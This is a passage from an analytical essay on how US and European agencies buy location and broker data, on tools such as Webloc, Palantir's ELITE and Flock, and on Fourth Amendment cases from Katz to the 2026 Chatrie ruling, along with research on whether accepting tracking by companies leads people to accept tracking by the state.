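For Webloc, then, the public record is missing one link between the app and the agency. The record is more complete for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank Interface of purchases by intelligence and security agencies, describes an internal CBP document on a pilot that ran from 2019 to 2021. In the document, CBP acknowledged that it had obtained location data that came from both SDKs and ad auctions, some of it directly from a broker and some through two commercial platforms. Some of the location readings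 that apps sent out for advertising therefore reached a federal agency.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, bought licences running from September 2025 to September 2026 for Webloc and its companion tool for searching social media, Tangles. The licences are worth up to $2.3 million. The Navy's intelligence office bought Webloc in 2021, and an Army command bought it in 2022. Local customers have included the police in Los Angeles and in Elk Grove, a Californian suburb.

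Police in Tucson, Arizona, said they had bought the two tools for sex-trafficking investigations. They then used the tools to investigate a string of thefts that included thousands of dollars' worth of cigarettes, and found an apartment that the same phones returned to after each crime. They also used the system to monitor protests when presidential candidates visited. This is function creep within a single department, which noted in its report that the system had uses across the agency.

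It is less clear how much Tangles achieves. A spokesman for the sheriff of Pinal County, Arizona, said one of the sheriff's analysts had used it only a few times. The Texas Observer contacted 80 public defender offices and a network of more than 60 immigration lawyers, and none could offer an example of Tangles appearing in court records. A civil liberties lawyer told the Observer that the technology was either a huge waste of money or something the police were hiding from judges and defendants.

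Much of the underlying data is also wrong. Citizen Lab argues that this hardly matters for tracking a chosen person, since 90 per cent of the records can be bad as long as the good ones include the target's phone. That is true when police already have someone in mind, but when they search for everyone who was at a location, a bad coordinate can put a stranger at the scene of a crime.

### What the agencies disclose

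The US government calls data that anyone can buy, including its own agencies, "commercially available information." In January 2022, the ODNI Senior Advisory Group (2022), a panel of outside advisers to the director of national intelligence, reported on how the eighteen American intelligence agencies use it. The director's office released a partly declassified version of the report in June 2023, after pressure from Senator Ron Wyden and a records request from EPIC (Baumohl, 2023, *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*).

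The panel had no doubt that the data was useful. It also wrote that companies now sell information "on nearly everyone" of a kind that the government could once have obtained, if at all, only by targeting a particular person for a stated reason. It found that the agencies did not know what data they had. Earlier attempts to find out from procurement records had failed, so the panel's first recommendation was to catalogue the data. The panel did not study data that companies sell only to governments, so the whole trade is larger than the part it covered.

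In May 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued common rules for intelligence agencies on commercially available information. The rules left each agency some flexibility to suit its mission, according to ODNI's *Commercially Available Information*. A later policy replaced them and was amended in February 2025. It requires regular reports, including annual ones to Congress, according to the summary in *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*.

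The first public report, released in September 2026, is short, but it gives figures on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy and on some of their spending. Sherman (2026) points out in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that this reporting has widened the transparency gap between those agencies and federal law enforcement. He wants Congress to make federal law enforcement disclose what data it buys and how it uses that data. The new reporting does not cover ICE, one of the best-known buyers of location data, because ICE is not one of the eighteen intelligence agencies.

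In 2023 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress that the bureau was not buying location data derived from internet advertising. He said it had bought such data earlier for a national security pilot and now used a court-authorised process. In 2025 staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board confirmed that the FBI did not buy continuous location data in real time, which leaves open whether it bought historical location data.

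On 18 March 2026 Wyden read Wray's statement to the current FBI director, Kash Patel, asked whether it still held, and asked him to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel replied that the bureau bought commercially available information consistent with the law and that this information had produced "valuable intelligence". The Washington Times (2026) reported his answer as confirmation that the FBI buys location data. That is the natural reading, since Patel could have repeated Wray's denial. However, *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash* (Uren, 2026) quotes an answer about purchased information in general.

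Less is public about the military's use of commercial data. The known Webloc contracts date from 2021 to 2023. An intelligence bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require defence intelligence units to avoid buying the same data twice, which suggests that they don't keep good track of their purchases. Faiza Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. This is a warning about what is possible, and the same fear was behind Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

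### Addresses for a million people

To arrest someone, an immigration officer mostly needs a current address. ICE relies more on large data companies than on phone tracking to find addresses, and it spends far more on them.

From September 2020 to March 2025, the defence contractor CACI ran a "continuous monitoring and alert service" for ICE. The government committed about $106 million to the contract, which required a system that could monitor one million people. Wilkinson's *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters* (2026) describes both this contract and its $125 million successor, which ICE awarded in September 2026 to a subsidiary of the information company Thomson Reuters. More than 50 companies answered ICE's first inquiry, but ICE received only one offer.

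ICE said it wanted the new service to draw on the contractor's own data, court and property records, social media, travel data and phone locations, and to spot criminal and fraudulent behaviour "before crime and fraud can materialize". Patrick Eddington, a longtime critic of federal surveillance, told Wilkinson that most research shows nobody can consistently predict who will become a criminal. ICE has published no evidence that CACI's service did so in four and a half years. The dependable part of such a service is the routine alert when a new address turns up for someone on the list.

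LexisNexis, another seller of personal records, has a similar role. According to 404 Media's *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*, ICE plans to spend millions more on the company's data, partly for the officers who carry out deportations.

Calling all of this "commercial data" is slightly misleading. The FTC found in 2014 that brokers gather bankruptcy filings and voter registrations as well as purchases and web browsing, and court and property records also come from government offices. Some of what ICE buys is therefore information that people gave to one part of the state, and that a company then collected, cleaned up and sold to another. The company's work in assembling these records still matters, because in the 1960s Frank Horton relied on records being scattered to protect people.

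### Palantir's software and what goes into it

Palantir sells software that joins an organisation's separate databases so staff can search them as one. It does not mainly sell data. Its founders adapted the idea from fraud detection at the payment company PayPal, and the CIA's venture fund was an early investor, so its origins are in both commerce and the state and have little to do with advertising. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent department of ICE and CBP, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that Palantir had been a contractor for 14 years.

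ICE agents use Palantir's case management system, ICM. The American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation critical of the company, lists what it brings together in a factsheet, AFSC (2026): immigration and employment history, biometrics, location, financial activity and number plates, along with social media profiles and family relationships from data brokers. In April 2025 ICE added $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, it has three functions:

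- to help officers find and arrest the people ICE wants to remove first, such as gang members and those who have overstayed a visa
- to track people who leave the country on their own, in near real time
- to organise deportations more efficiently.

The contract text in OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir* shows that ICE justified choosing Palantir partly because the company's systems were already taking in data from ICE, the rest of DHS and outside sources. Once a contractor has joined an agency's databases, it becomes the cheapest choice for the agency's next project using them. Fortune (2025) reported that Palantir has since won work from the agency that decides green card and citizenship applications. Bastion Daily, a little-known news site, puts the spending ceiling of a February 2026 DHS-wide purchasing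 agreement with the company at $1 billion.

Another Palantir tool, ELITE, shows officers a map of people they might deport, with a file on each. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, summarises 404 Media's reporting that ELITE also gives a "confidence score" for each person's current address. Officers can use the tool to choose which neighbourhoods to visit. ELITE combines data from private suppliers with government databases, including that of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

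Medicaid patients gave their addresses so they could see a doctor. In January 2026, Medicaid officials improperly shared data about millions of people with ICE, which passed it to Palantir, according to court filings covered in NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. No data broker was involved. More than 20 Democratic state attorneys general had already sued over the sharing. Palantir said the dataset had since been purged.

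### Number plates

Police departments, towns, shopping centres and housing associations pay for Flock Safety's number-plate cameras, and a department that joins the network can usually search other members' images as well as its own.

In May 2025, 404 Media used search logs from a researcher's public records request to report that local officers had been looking up vehicles for immigration enforcement. ICE had no contract with Flock at the time. That August, Flock acknowledged it had run pilots with CBP and ICE's investigative branch, and said it had paused them. Epstein complains that when local police in Massachusetts acquire more surveillance equipment, federal agencies often benefit.

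An older network, the number-plate database run by Vigilant Solutions, fits the commercial pattern better. ICE gained access to it in 2018. Records that the ACLU published in 2019 described more than five billion sightings that private businesses, such as insurers and car parks, had collected for commercial purposes, and another 1.5 billion from police.

Flock is a different case, because most of its police customers wanted a policing tool and drivers did not give up data about their movements in return for a free service. The company connected the plate readers of thousands of departments that had never agreed to build a national system. A state can also build one itself, as in Britain, where police run a national number-plate service that takes in tens of millions of readings a day and keeps them for up to a year. Without Flock, the United States would probably still have plate readers,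 but in separate local systems that would be harder for federal agents to search.

### The government's own files

In March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another, citing waste and fraud. Agencies then linked several sets of records without needing a data broker.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed in April 2025 to help ICE find people. ICE sent it about 1.28 million names, and by August the IRS had matched about 47,000 of them. A court halted the sharing in November. Many immigrants without legal status file tax returns because the law requires it and the agency had long assured them that it kept returns confidential. Officials also connected SAVE, a service for checking immigration status, to Social Security records so that states could check voters' citizenship in bulk.

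State systems also run on the government's own files, which have a longer history than any data collected for advertising. People provided the information because the law required it, or as a condition of a benefit or a visa, and later one part of the government let another search it. This resembles the Dutch population register much more than it resembles Google. For example, *American Dragnet*, a 2022 Georgetown Law study, found that ICE had run face-recognition searches on the driving licence photographs of one in three American adults.

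In the 1960s, before the firms that now trade in personal data online existed, the planners of the national data centre already had the idea of putting every record in one place. Private companies did supply much of the software, and the habits of the data industry may have made the idea seem natural.

### Where the AI is

These systems use less AI than the titles of their critics' works suggest. Webloc filters coordinates, and tax officials matched names against a list. Reading number plates and comparing faces do need pattern-recognition software, and scoring addresses may partly rely on it. Language models are only now coming into use.

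The clearest plan for such a system came in October 2026, when DHS announced that it intended to give Penlink a no-bid contract for software that would let ICE investigators question billions of records in plain English. According to Wriston and Barragán (2026), in *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search*, the requirements call for an assistant that can summarise, map, translate and transcribe live wiretaps, call records, emails, financial records and data copied from seized phones. The plan has little to do with the data trade, since investigators generally obtain such material under a court order or by seizing a device. It is unclear from the notice whether the system will also include data from Webloc, another Penlink product. DHS's public list of AI tools includes a separate project to search translated wiretaps with a language model, listed as not yet deployed.

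| System | Data from companies | Data from the state | What AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webloc | Nearly all: phone locations from apps and advertising | Very little | Little |
| CACI and Thomson Reuters monitoring | Company files, social media, phone locations | Court and property records, often resold | Meant to flag future crime; no published evidence that it can |
| Palantir's ICM and ELITE | LexisNexis and other brokers' records | Immigration, biometric and Medicaid files | Scores how reliable an address is |
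| Flock | Images from cameras that businesses and housing associations pay for | Images from cameras that police and towns pay for | Reads plates and recognises vehicles |
| Tax and Social Security links | None | All | Little |
| Planned Penlink search system | Phone, email and social media records that companies must hand over | Live wiretaps and seized phones | Summarises, translates and answers questions |

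### Buying data in Europe

Some European governments buy commercial data even though they hold population registers and identity records that the United States lacks, and so should need it less. Hungary's domestic intelligence service has used Webloc since at least 2022. Citizen Lab and the investigative outlet VSquare found that Hungary's surveillance service bought six more licences in March 2026, along with dozens for Tangles and a "Full AI" package that adds face recognition and language analysis. Hungarian services were also trying to build their own similar tool. Six licences can serve only a few analysts, but each analyst could search the phones of a whole population.

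The Dutch intelligence oversight body reported in 2024 that the country's intelligence services had acquired bulk datasets. It said that most contained tens of millions of records and that most came from the internal systems of companies and institutions. Norway's oversight body found that the country's intelligence service was buying metadata, the records of who communicated with whom and when, without a clear legal basis.

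Interface surveyed people who oversee intelligence services in eleven democracies. All but one delegation said nobody tells them when an agency signs a new contract for data, and none could block such a contract. A lack of known purchases in a country is therefore weak evidence that its agencies don't buy data.

These agencies could already demand records from their own telephone companies, but a German analysis in about:intel suggests two reasons to buy advertising data as well. It is often more detailed, and it lets an agency obtain information it would presumably not have been allowed to collect itself, or only after a long authorisation procedure. It also covers phones abroad, which a domestic telephone company cannot be made to follow in the same way. On this account, the agencies had the technical means to get much of the data themselves, and the purchases mainly replace legal permission.

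### If the sales stopped

ICE's recent history offers a rough test of whether it depends on purchased phone location data. In 2023 an internal DHS report found that ICE and other parts of the department had broken federal law in buying such data, and ICE said it stopped using the data late that year. The next purchase of Webloc, a phone location tool, that Citizen Lab could confirm began in September 2025. In the fiscal year to September 2024, ICE removed about 271,000 people from the country, the most since 2014, while arrests by its deportation officers fell by a third.

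Neither number shows how useful the phone data was. Border agents had caught most of the people removed, and ICE attributed the fall in arrests to sending staff to the border. But this large deportation agency evidently kept working without the phone data, while still buying addresses from other companies.

ICE uses both company and government data to find people's addresses. It was already paying CACI and LexisNexis when the government fought states in court for Medicaid records and asked the tax agency for the addresses of over a million people. The government probably would not have done this if the brokers' addresses had been good enough. Its own files had gaps too. The tax agency matched fewer than 4% of the names, and ICE kept paying LexisNexis. With only one of the two sources, officers would go to more wrong addresses, and ICE would need more staff to make the same number of arrests.

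ICE depends more on the government's own records than on data brokers, though. A broker can tell ICE where someone lives, but only government records establish whether it may deport them. If every broker closed, ICE would still have a list of people to look for, because that list comes from immigration files.

States rely more on company data to watch people who have done nothing to enter a government file. Ministries don't keep registers of who attended a demonstration or visited a clinic, and a phone's location history is the closest substitute. The claim that companies supplied the state with its means of surveillance is strongest in these cases.

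Even so, police have a partial substitute in the tower dump, a list of every phone that connected to a mobile mast during a set period. ICE wants Penlink's new system to hold tower dumps, among other records. They locate phones less precisely than GPS and cover hours, whereas Webloc covers years. Police also have to get them from the telephone company, usually with a judge's order. According to Wray, the FBI was relying on a court-authorised process for location data in 2023.

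## Did the law yield to practices people had tolerated?

Since the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), American police have normally needed a warrant to demand a phone's location records from a company. If they buy similar records from a broker, no federal statute requires a warrant, and the Court has never decided whether the Constitution does. The rule that some critics blame most dates from the 1970s, so the timing fits poorly with their view that judges and legislators accepted police use of this data because people had put up with commercial tracking.

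Everyday practice can influence American privacy law because the leading test of privacy depends on what people can reasonably expect. People often say that tracking by companies "set a precedent" for tracking by governments, meaning that it came first and made government tracking look normal. Companies like Google can't set a legal precedent, even if their users agree to be tracked, because a legal precedent is a court decision that other courts must follow in similar cases.

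### Katz and the records that companies hold

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, which a judge or magistrate may issue only if there is a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence. If a police method does not count as a "search", the amendment doesn't restrict it, which is why many privacy cases depend on whether a method was a search.

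For a long time the Court mainly asked whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property. In Katz v. United States (1967), FBI agents had fixed a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded a gambler's calls. The Court held that this was a search, although nobody had entered the booth. Justice John Marshall Harlan added a test that the Court later adopted. Under this test, the person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to recognise that expectation as reasonable.

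Two later cases produced the third-party doctrine. In United States v. Miller (1976), investigators had obtained a suspected bootlegger's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect these records, because he had voluntarily given the banks the information and taken the risk that they would pass it on. That stretched the meaning of "voluntarily", since a 1970 law required banks to keep such records, partly so that investigators could use them.

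In Smith v. Maryland (1979), a telephone company had logged, at the request of the police, the numbers that a robbery suspect dialled from home. In a passage quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Administering the Fourth Amendment in the Digital Age*, Justice Harry Blackmun doubted that callers expect those numbers to stay private. He reasoned that callers know the company needs the numbers to connect and bill their calls.

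In both decisions, the justices inferred what people had accepted from their use of a bank or a telephone, not from a survey. In his separate opinion in Chatrie, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether anyone seriously thinks that most Americans expect no privacy in records held by their banks, pharmacists and doctors.

Congress responded to these rulings by adding some protections. In 1978 it gave bank customers a right, with exceptions, to be told when a federal agency wants their records and to object. In 1986 it required police to get a court order before logging dialled numbers, though the judge must grant the order if the government certifies that the information is relevant. Both protections are weaker than a warrant requirement, but Congress passed them at a time when most people used banks and telephones without complaint.

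The doctrine was therefore already in force when online tracking began, but tracking expanded what it covered. In 1979 the doctrine let the government obtain a list of phone numbers, and by the 2010s the government was relying on it to obtain records of a person's movements over months.

### Does protection shrink as people get used to tracking?

Marinotti's *Escaping Circularity* describes the usual complaint about the Katz test, that courts supposedly base their decisions on what society expects while society bases its expectations on what courts decide. In the version that matters for the preparation claim, companies track people, who grow used to it and expect less privacy. Courts then protect less, the police do more, and people's expectations fall again.

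Some rulings fit this pattern. In California v. Ciraolo (1986), police flew over a man's fenced back garden at 1,000 feet without a warrant and saw marijuana plants. The Court held that this was not a search, partly because private and commercial flights were routine and any passenger could have looked down. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), the Court held that police had searched a home by scanning it from outside with a heat-sensing device, but limited the rule to technology "not in general public use". Thermal cameras that plug into a phone now cost a few hundred dollars, so the protection could weaken without anyone deciding that it should.

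The Court had already considered the danger in a footnote to Smith. It imagined the government announcing on television that officers could now enter any home without a warrant. People would stop expecting privacy at home, but the Court said their lowered expectations could not settle the matter and judges would have to ask what protection people ought to have. In Kyllo, it said it wanted to preserve the degree of privacy that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. Judges who use that baseline have no reason to consider what people have since got used to. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that courts almost never apply the first half of Harlan's test, which concerns what the person actually expected.

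Whether rulings change public expectations is something researchers can measure. Kugler and Strahilevitz, in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity* (2017), surveyed Americans about the privacy of their phones before and after Riley v. California. In that 2014 case, the Court held that police need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. It was a good test because the ruling was clear, unanimous and widely reported. The researchers used samples weighted to match the census and asked at four points:

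- just before the ruling
- just after it
- one year later
- two years later.

Just after the ruling, expectations of privacy in phone contents rose slightly, but only among the 40 per cent of people who said they had heard of the decision. A year later the rise had disappeared, and after two years expectations were still where they had been before the ruling. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that, in the longer term, circularity "appears to be a myth".

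The study provides good evidence against one link in the circle, the idea that court rulings shape people's expectations of privacy. It did not test whether commercial practice shapes those expectations, which the preparation claim depends on. A court decision is in the news briefly, while phones prompt their owners for location access every week for years. Riley also increased protection, so people who already thought their phones were private had little reason to change their minds.

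Expectations may be easier to change by telling people what others think. *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (2024) reports a survey and an experiment with 118 American adults recruited online, whose views on whether an expectation of privacy is reasonable shifted strongly once they had this information. The sample is small, but the finding matters in court because lawyers cite figures on how many people have accepted a feature, as the government did in Chatrie.

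### Carpenter and the phone that everyone carries

Carpenter v. United States (2018) was the first big test of the third-party doctrine against modern phone records. Police investigating a string of Radio Shack robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of the phone masts Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. One carrier supplied 127 days of records, which logged his position 101 times a day on average, each time to within an area between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles.

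The Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days or more of such records was a search. It declined to apply Miller and Smith because location records reveal far more than cheques or dialled numbers do, and because people do not really share them, since nobody can easily live without a phone and the phone creates the records automatically. The majority called its decision narrow. It left Miller and Smith in force and did not say whether police needed a warrant for less than a week of data.

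According to the circularity argument, courts will protect phone records less as phones spread. In Carpenter, the Court treated the spread of phones as a reason to protect the records more, because people who have no practical choice about carrying a phone have not agreed to share their records.

### Chatrie: two hours, and a feature the user switched on

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a given place at a given time. They sent it to Google, whose Location History feature recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within around 20 metres. More than 500 million people had switched the feature on. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

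The search had three steps:

1. Google supplied the locations, without names, of 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery.
2. The police picked nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside the circle.
3. The police picked three, and Google supplied their names. One was Okello Chatrie.

The government argued that this was not a search because two hours of movements reveal little and Chatrie had chosen to turn the feature on. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected both arguments by six votes to three.

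Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six. In her view, the amendment applies to a brief intrusion as much as to a long one. She pointed out that a single trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally can be private, and that the police can choose any two hours from a complete record, so a short request does little to limit their power.

On the question of choice, Kagan looked at how people come to switch the feature on. Google asked repeatedly, and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. It did not explain in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location, or that the police might get the data. Kagan wrote that nearly everything on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, and that people do not give up their rights by doing ordinary things on their phones. The ruling comes close to recognising digital resignation,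 which had no legal standing before, because it does not treat a tap on "yes" under that kind of pressure as consent to police access.

The government stressed that only about a third of Google account holders used the feature, which suggested that people did not need it. Its lawyer conceded at the hearing that the case would be "much closer" if the figure were 80 per cent. Kagan refused to make the right depend on any percentage. But even on the government's theory, a feature gains protection as more people accept it, again the opposite of what the circularity argument predicts.

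Gorsuch agreed with the result but would drop the Katz test. He would ask whether the data belonged to Chatrie, and thought it did, because Google's terms called it the user's information and let him edit, export or delete it. That approach doesn't depend on public attitudes, but it would give more weight to terms of service, which companies write.

### The dissent, and what went back

Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent that Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett joined in part, argued for keeping the third-party doctrine. He compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a record of a customer's trips and gives useful advice in return. A grand jury could always have demanded the agency's records. Alito thought Chatrie had made a similar bargain, and noted that most account holders did without Location History. Barrett, who accepts Carpenter, also thought Chatrie had disclosed his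 public movements voluntarily.

Alito's best point concerns bank records. Payment cards are about as indispensable as phones, and a card statement can show which clinics, churches and bars a person visits. Yet police need no warrant for it, because Miller remains good law. The majority gave no clear reason for protecting phone location records but not bank records. Public tolerance doesn't explain the difference either, since people rely on both phones and cards. The better explanation is legal precedent, since the Court ruled on bank records in 1976 and has not revisited that decision.

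The Court did not decide whether the search of Chatrie's data was lawful. It sent that question back to the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, which must decide whether the warrant was specific enough and supported by enough evidence at each of the three steps. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have found the last two steps unlawful because the officers chose whom to examine without returning to a magistrate. The officers had first asked for further data on all 19 users, and cut the list only because Google insisted.

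Chatrie will probably gain nothing from the ruling. Courts can admit evidence from a defective warrant if the police relied on it in good faith, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) predicts that this exception will almost certainly apply to him. Google had already moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Alito complained that the Court was ruling on an obsolete technique. But other apps still keep locations on their servers. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, which collects precise locations and states no particular limit on how long it may keep them.

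The reasoning may extend further. The law firm WilmerHale, which filed a brief in the case supporting neither side, argues in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* that the ruling lays the groundwork for protecting emails, photographs and calendars on a company's servers. The firm is more cautious about shopping and search histories, which Alito warned could be next.

### Buying what a warrant would otherwise cover

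If the police want to know who was at a Starbucks on a certain afternoon, Chatrie normally requires them to get a warrant before demanding the company's records. But if a broker holds similar location data from other apps on those customers' phones, the police can buy it.

| How a federal agency gets the record | What it generally needs | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Demands phone locations from a company | A warrant, except in emergencies | Carpenter and Chatrie |
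| Demands account records from a bank | A subpoena or similar demand, usually with notice to the customer | Miller and the 1978 statute |
| Has a phone company log dialled numbers | A court order that the judge must grant if the government certifies relevance | Smith and the 1986 statute |
| Buys phone locations from a broker | No court order | No Supreme Court ruling or federal statute |

Part of the gap comes from a law Congress wrote in 1986, before companies traded app data. With some exceptions, it bars telephone and email companies from voluntarily giving their customers' records to the government, but it generally does not cover data brokers or apps that are not communications services. After Carpenter, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant for data it bought.

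Kagan's opinion in Chatrie does not mention government purchases of data, and lawyers can use it to argue either side. She was concerned that the government could look up anyone's past movements in a ready-made database, and that danger is the same if the government pays for access. She also rejected the idea that companies can freely pass on what people share through normal phone use. The first batch of Google's data had no names attached, like a broker's data, and the Court still treated obtaining it as part of the search.

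There are also arguments against requiring a warrant for purchased data. The Court described police who "demand" information, and the Fourth Amendment limits the government, not companies that choose to sell. An agency might argue that buying what any advertiser can buy is not a search. One of Kagan's reasons for protecting Location History was that the user consults and edits it like a journal, which isn't true of a broker's file. The argument for requiring a warrant seems stronger to the extent that the Court meant what it wrote about the power to watch everyone, but a lower court could reasonably decide otherwise.

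Courts may not get to rule on these practices soon. A defendant can challenge a search only after learning of it, and defence lawyers in Texas found no mention in court records of one tool used for such searches. Agencies that buy data for intelligence work may never bring anyone to trial.

Congress could close the gap itself, and in April 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Biden administration opposed it, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data. The Senate never voted on it. Also in April 2024, Congress barred brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Montana went further in 2025 and restricted purchases by its own agencies.

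A majority of the House objected to the trade, so these votes do not suggest that lawmakers stopped minding because the public had. The agencies that use the data also had allies in the executive branch. The gap also affects what companies can refuse. Berger (2026), in *These Democrats Are Helping Trump Renew His Spying Powers*, cites a New York Times report that the Pentagon's Emil Michael had asked Anthropic to allow the analysis of commercial bulk data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. If buying the data is legal, a contract for "all lawful uses" covers it.

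### Section 702, repealed but still running

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the statute behind PRISM, lets agencies monitor foreign targets without a separate court order for each. Congress passed it in 2008 to authorise a warrantless programme that the Bush administration had built in secret and the New York Times had exposed in 2005. Congress did change the law to fit an existing practice, but the practice was the state's own, and the public could not have tolerated it before learning of it.

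Officials can also search the database by name for Americans whose messages to a target were collected. Berger, an opponent of the programme, cites FBI figures of up to 3.4 million searches about Americans in 2021, though the bureau's count fell sharply after it tightened its rules. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that, under the Fourth Amendment, such a search is a separate event from the original collection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) describes how a district court then relied on Riley to rule that such a search requires a warrant. The secret court that supervises the programme has disagreed.

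Congress failed to renew Section 702 of FISA in June 2026, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that it had lapsed at the end of 12 June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the whole title containing Section 702 was automatically repealed that day, but a transition rule keeps existing orders and instructions to companies in force until they expire. Lawmakers and their aides have said that the secret court approved a year of surveillance in March 2026, and Berger gives the end date as 17 March 2027. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* had made the same point before the deadline, in response to claims that the programme would "go dark".

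Companies can't easily use the repeal as a reason to stop cooperating. The secret court can still enforce the instructions and hold a company in contempt, and the companies keep their protection from lawsuits. In Yahoo's failed challenge of 2008, the court held that it could enforce instructions issued under an earlier statute even after that statute had expired.

If Congress does not act on Section 702 before the orders run out, agencies will generally need an individual order for each target and must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to prepare alternatives, including an executive order if necessary. Rival bills would renew the law unchanged or require a warrant for searches about Americans. The warrant requirement failed on a tied House vote in 2024, when Donald Trump was urging Republicans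 to kill the law. As president, he has asked for an extension without changes. In late November, the law's supporters were still trying to renew it, and reformers wanted to attach a ban on warrantless data purchases.

### Europe protects the record and exempts the agency

European law has no equivalent of the third-party doctrine. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data as such, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers a record whether or not the person expected it to stay private. Someone who gives data to a shop keeps rights over it. So people don't lose protection by getting used to tracking, as American critics fear, although they can still click through consent forms they haven't read.

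The weak point in EU protections is national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state. The GDPR does not apply to an intelligence agency's own security work, and police forces have separate, looser rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

In October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on British, French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep or hand over records about everyone. It held that EU law applies to such orders despite the exemption for national security, and that governments may require blanket retention only for a limited time and when they face a serious threat to national security. If an agency collects the data itself, only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights apply. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the convention, found that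 Britain's bulk interception had violated the right to privacy, but it allowed bulk interception in principle if a country has adequate safeguards.

When an agency buys personal data from a broker, the broker must obey the GDPR and needs a legal basis for the sale, so a data-protection authority could act against it. The agency may be outside the regulation, and the overseers Interface surveyed mostly never hear about the contract.

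The exemption also leads to uneven scrutiny of American and European agencies. In July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because Section 702 gave Europeans too little protection from American agencies. The same court has much less power over what a European agency collects for itself.

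## Does accepting tracking by companies lead people to accept it from the state?

The Chatrie ruling settled a legal question but left open whether years of agreeing to tracking by companies have made people mind government surveillance less. Surveys show that people who tolerate tracking by companies also tend to tolerate it from the state. They cannot show that one attitude produces the other, and some of their results fit badly with that idea.

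### Why the common comes to seem right

Selinger and Rhee (2021) argue in *Normalizing Surveillance* that surveillance typically becomes normalised because people come to view it favourably once it is widespread. They think this can reduce people's autonomy and make further losses of privacy and civil liberties more likely. Sceptics call such predictions speculative, and Selinger and Rhee respond with findings from moral psychology.

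People tend to treat what is common as right. *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard et al., 2018) confirmed this in nine experiments on selfish and generous behaviour. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd et al., 2024) reports six studies, with 2,671 participants in all, in which people changed their beliefs about what people ought to do after being told how common or uncommon various behaviours were.

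The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* draws on a survey in which more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes. People who thought a behaviour was frequent also tended to think it was easier to justify. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a correlation of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect match) between how common and how appropriate people considered 150 everyday behaviours. The causation behind that correlation could run either way, since people also avoid doing what they think is wrong. The experiments are better evidence of cause because the researchers controlled how common a behaviour appeared.

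Applying this to surveillance takes two further assumptions. The first is that the effect extends from what ordinary people do, which the experiments tested, to what organisations do to people, which is what surveillance mostly is. The second is that the effect remains strong outside a person's own group. Goldring and Heiphetz (2020) found that it was significantly weaker when the behaviour was that of another group, and few people think of Google or the police as their own group. People do see friends and colleagues carrying phones, so the effect may better explain why carrying a tracked phone seems acceptable than why the tracking does.

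The experiments also show that when a behaviour is common, people come to see that same behaviour as right. For tracking by companies to prepare people for tracking by the state, their approval would have to spread to state tracking, which is a different practice with different consequences.

### Small steps

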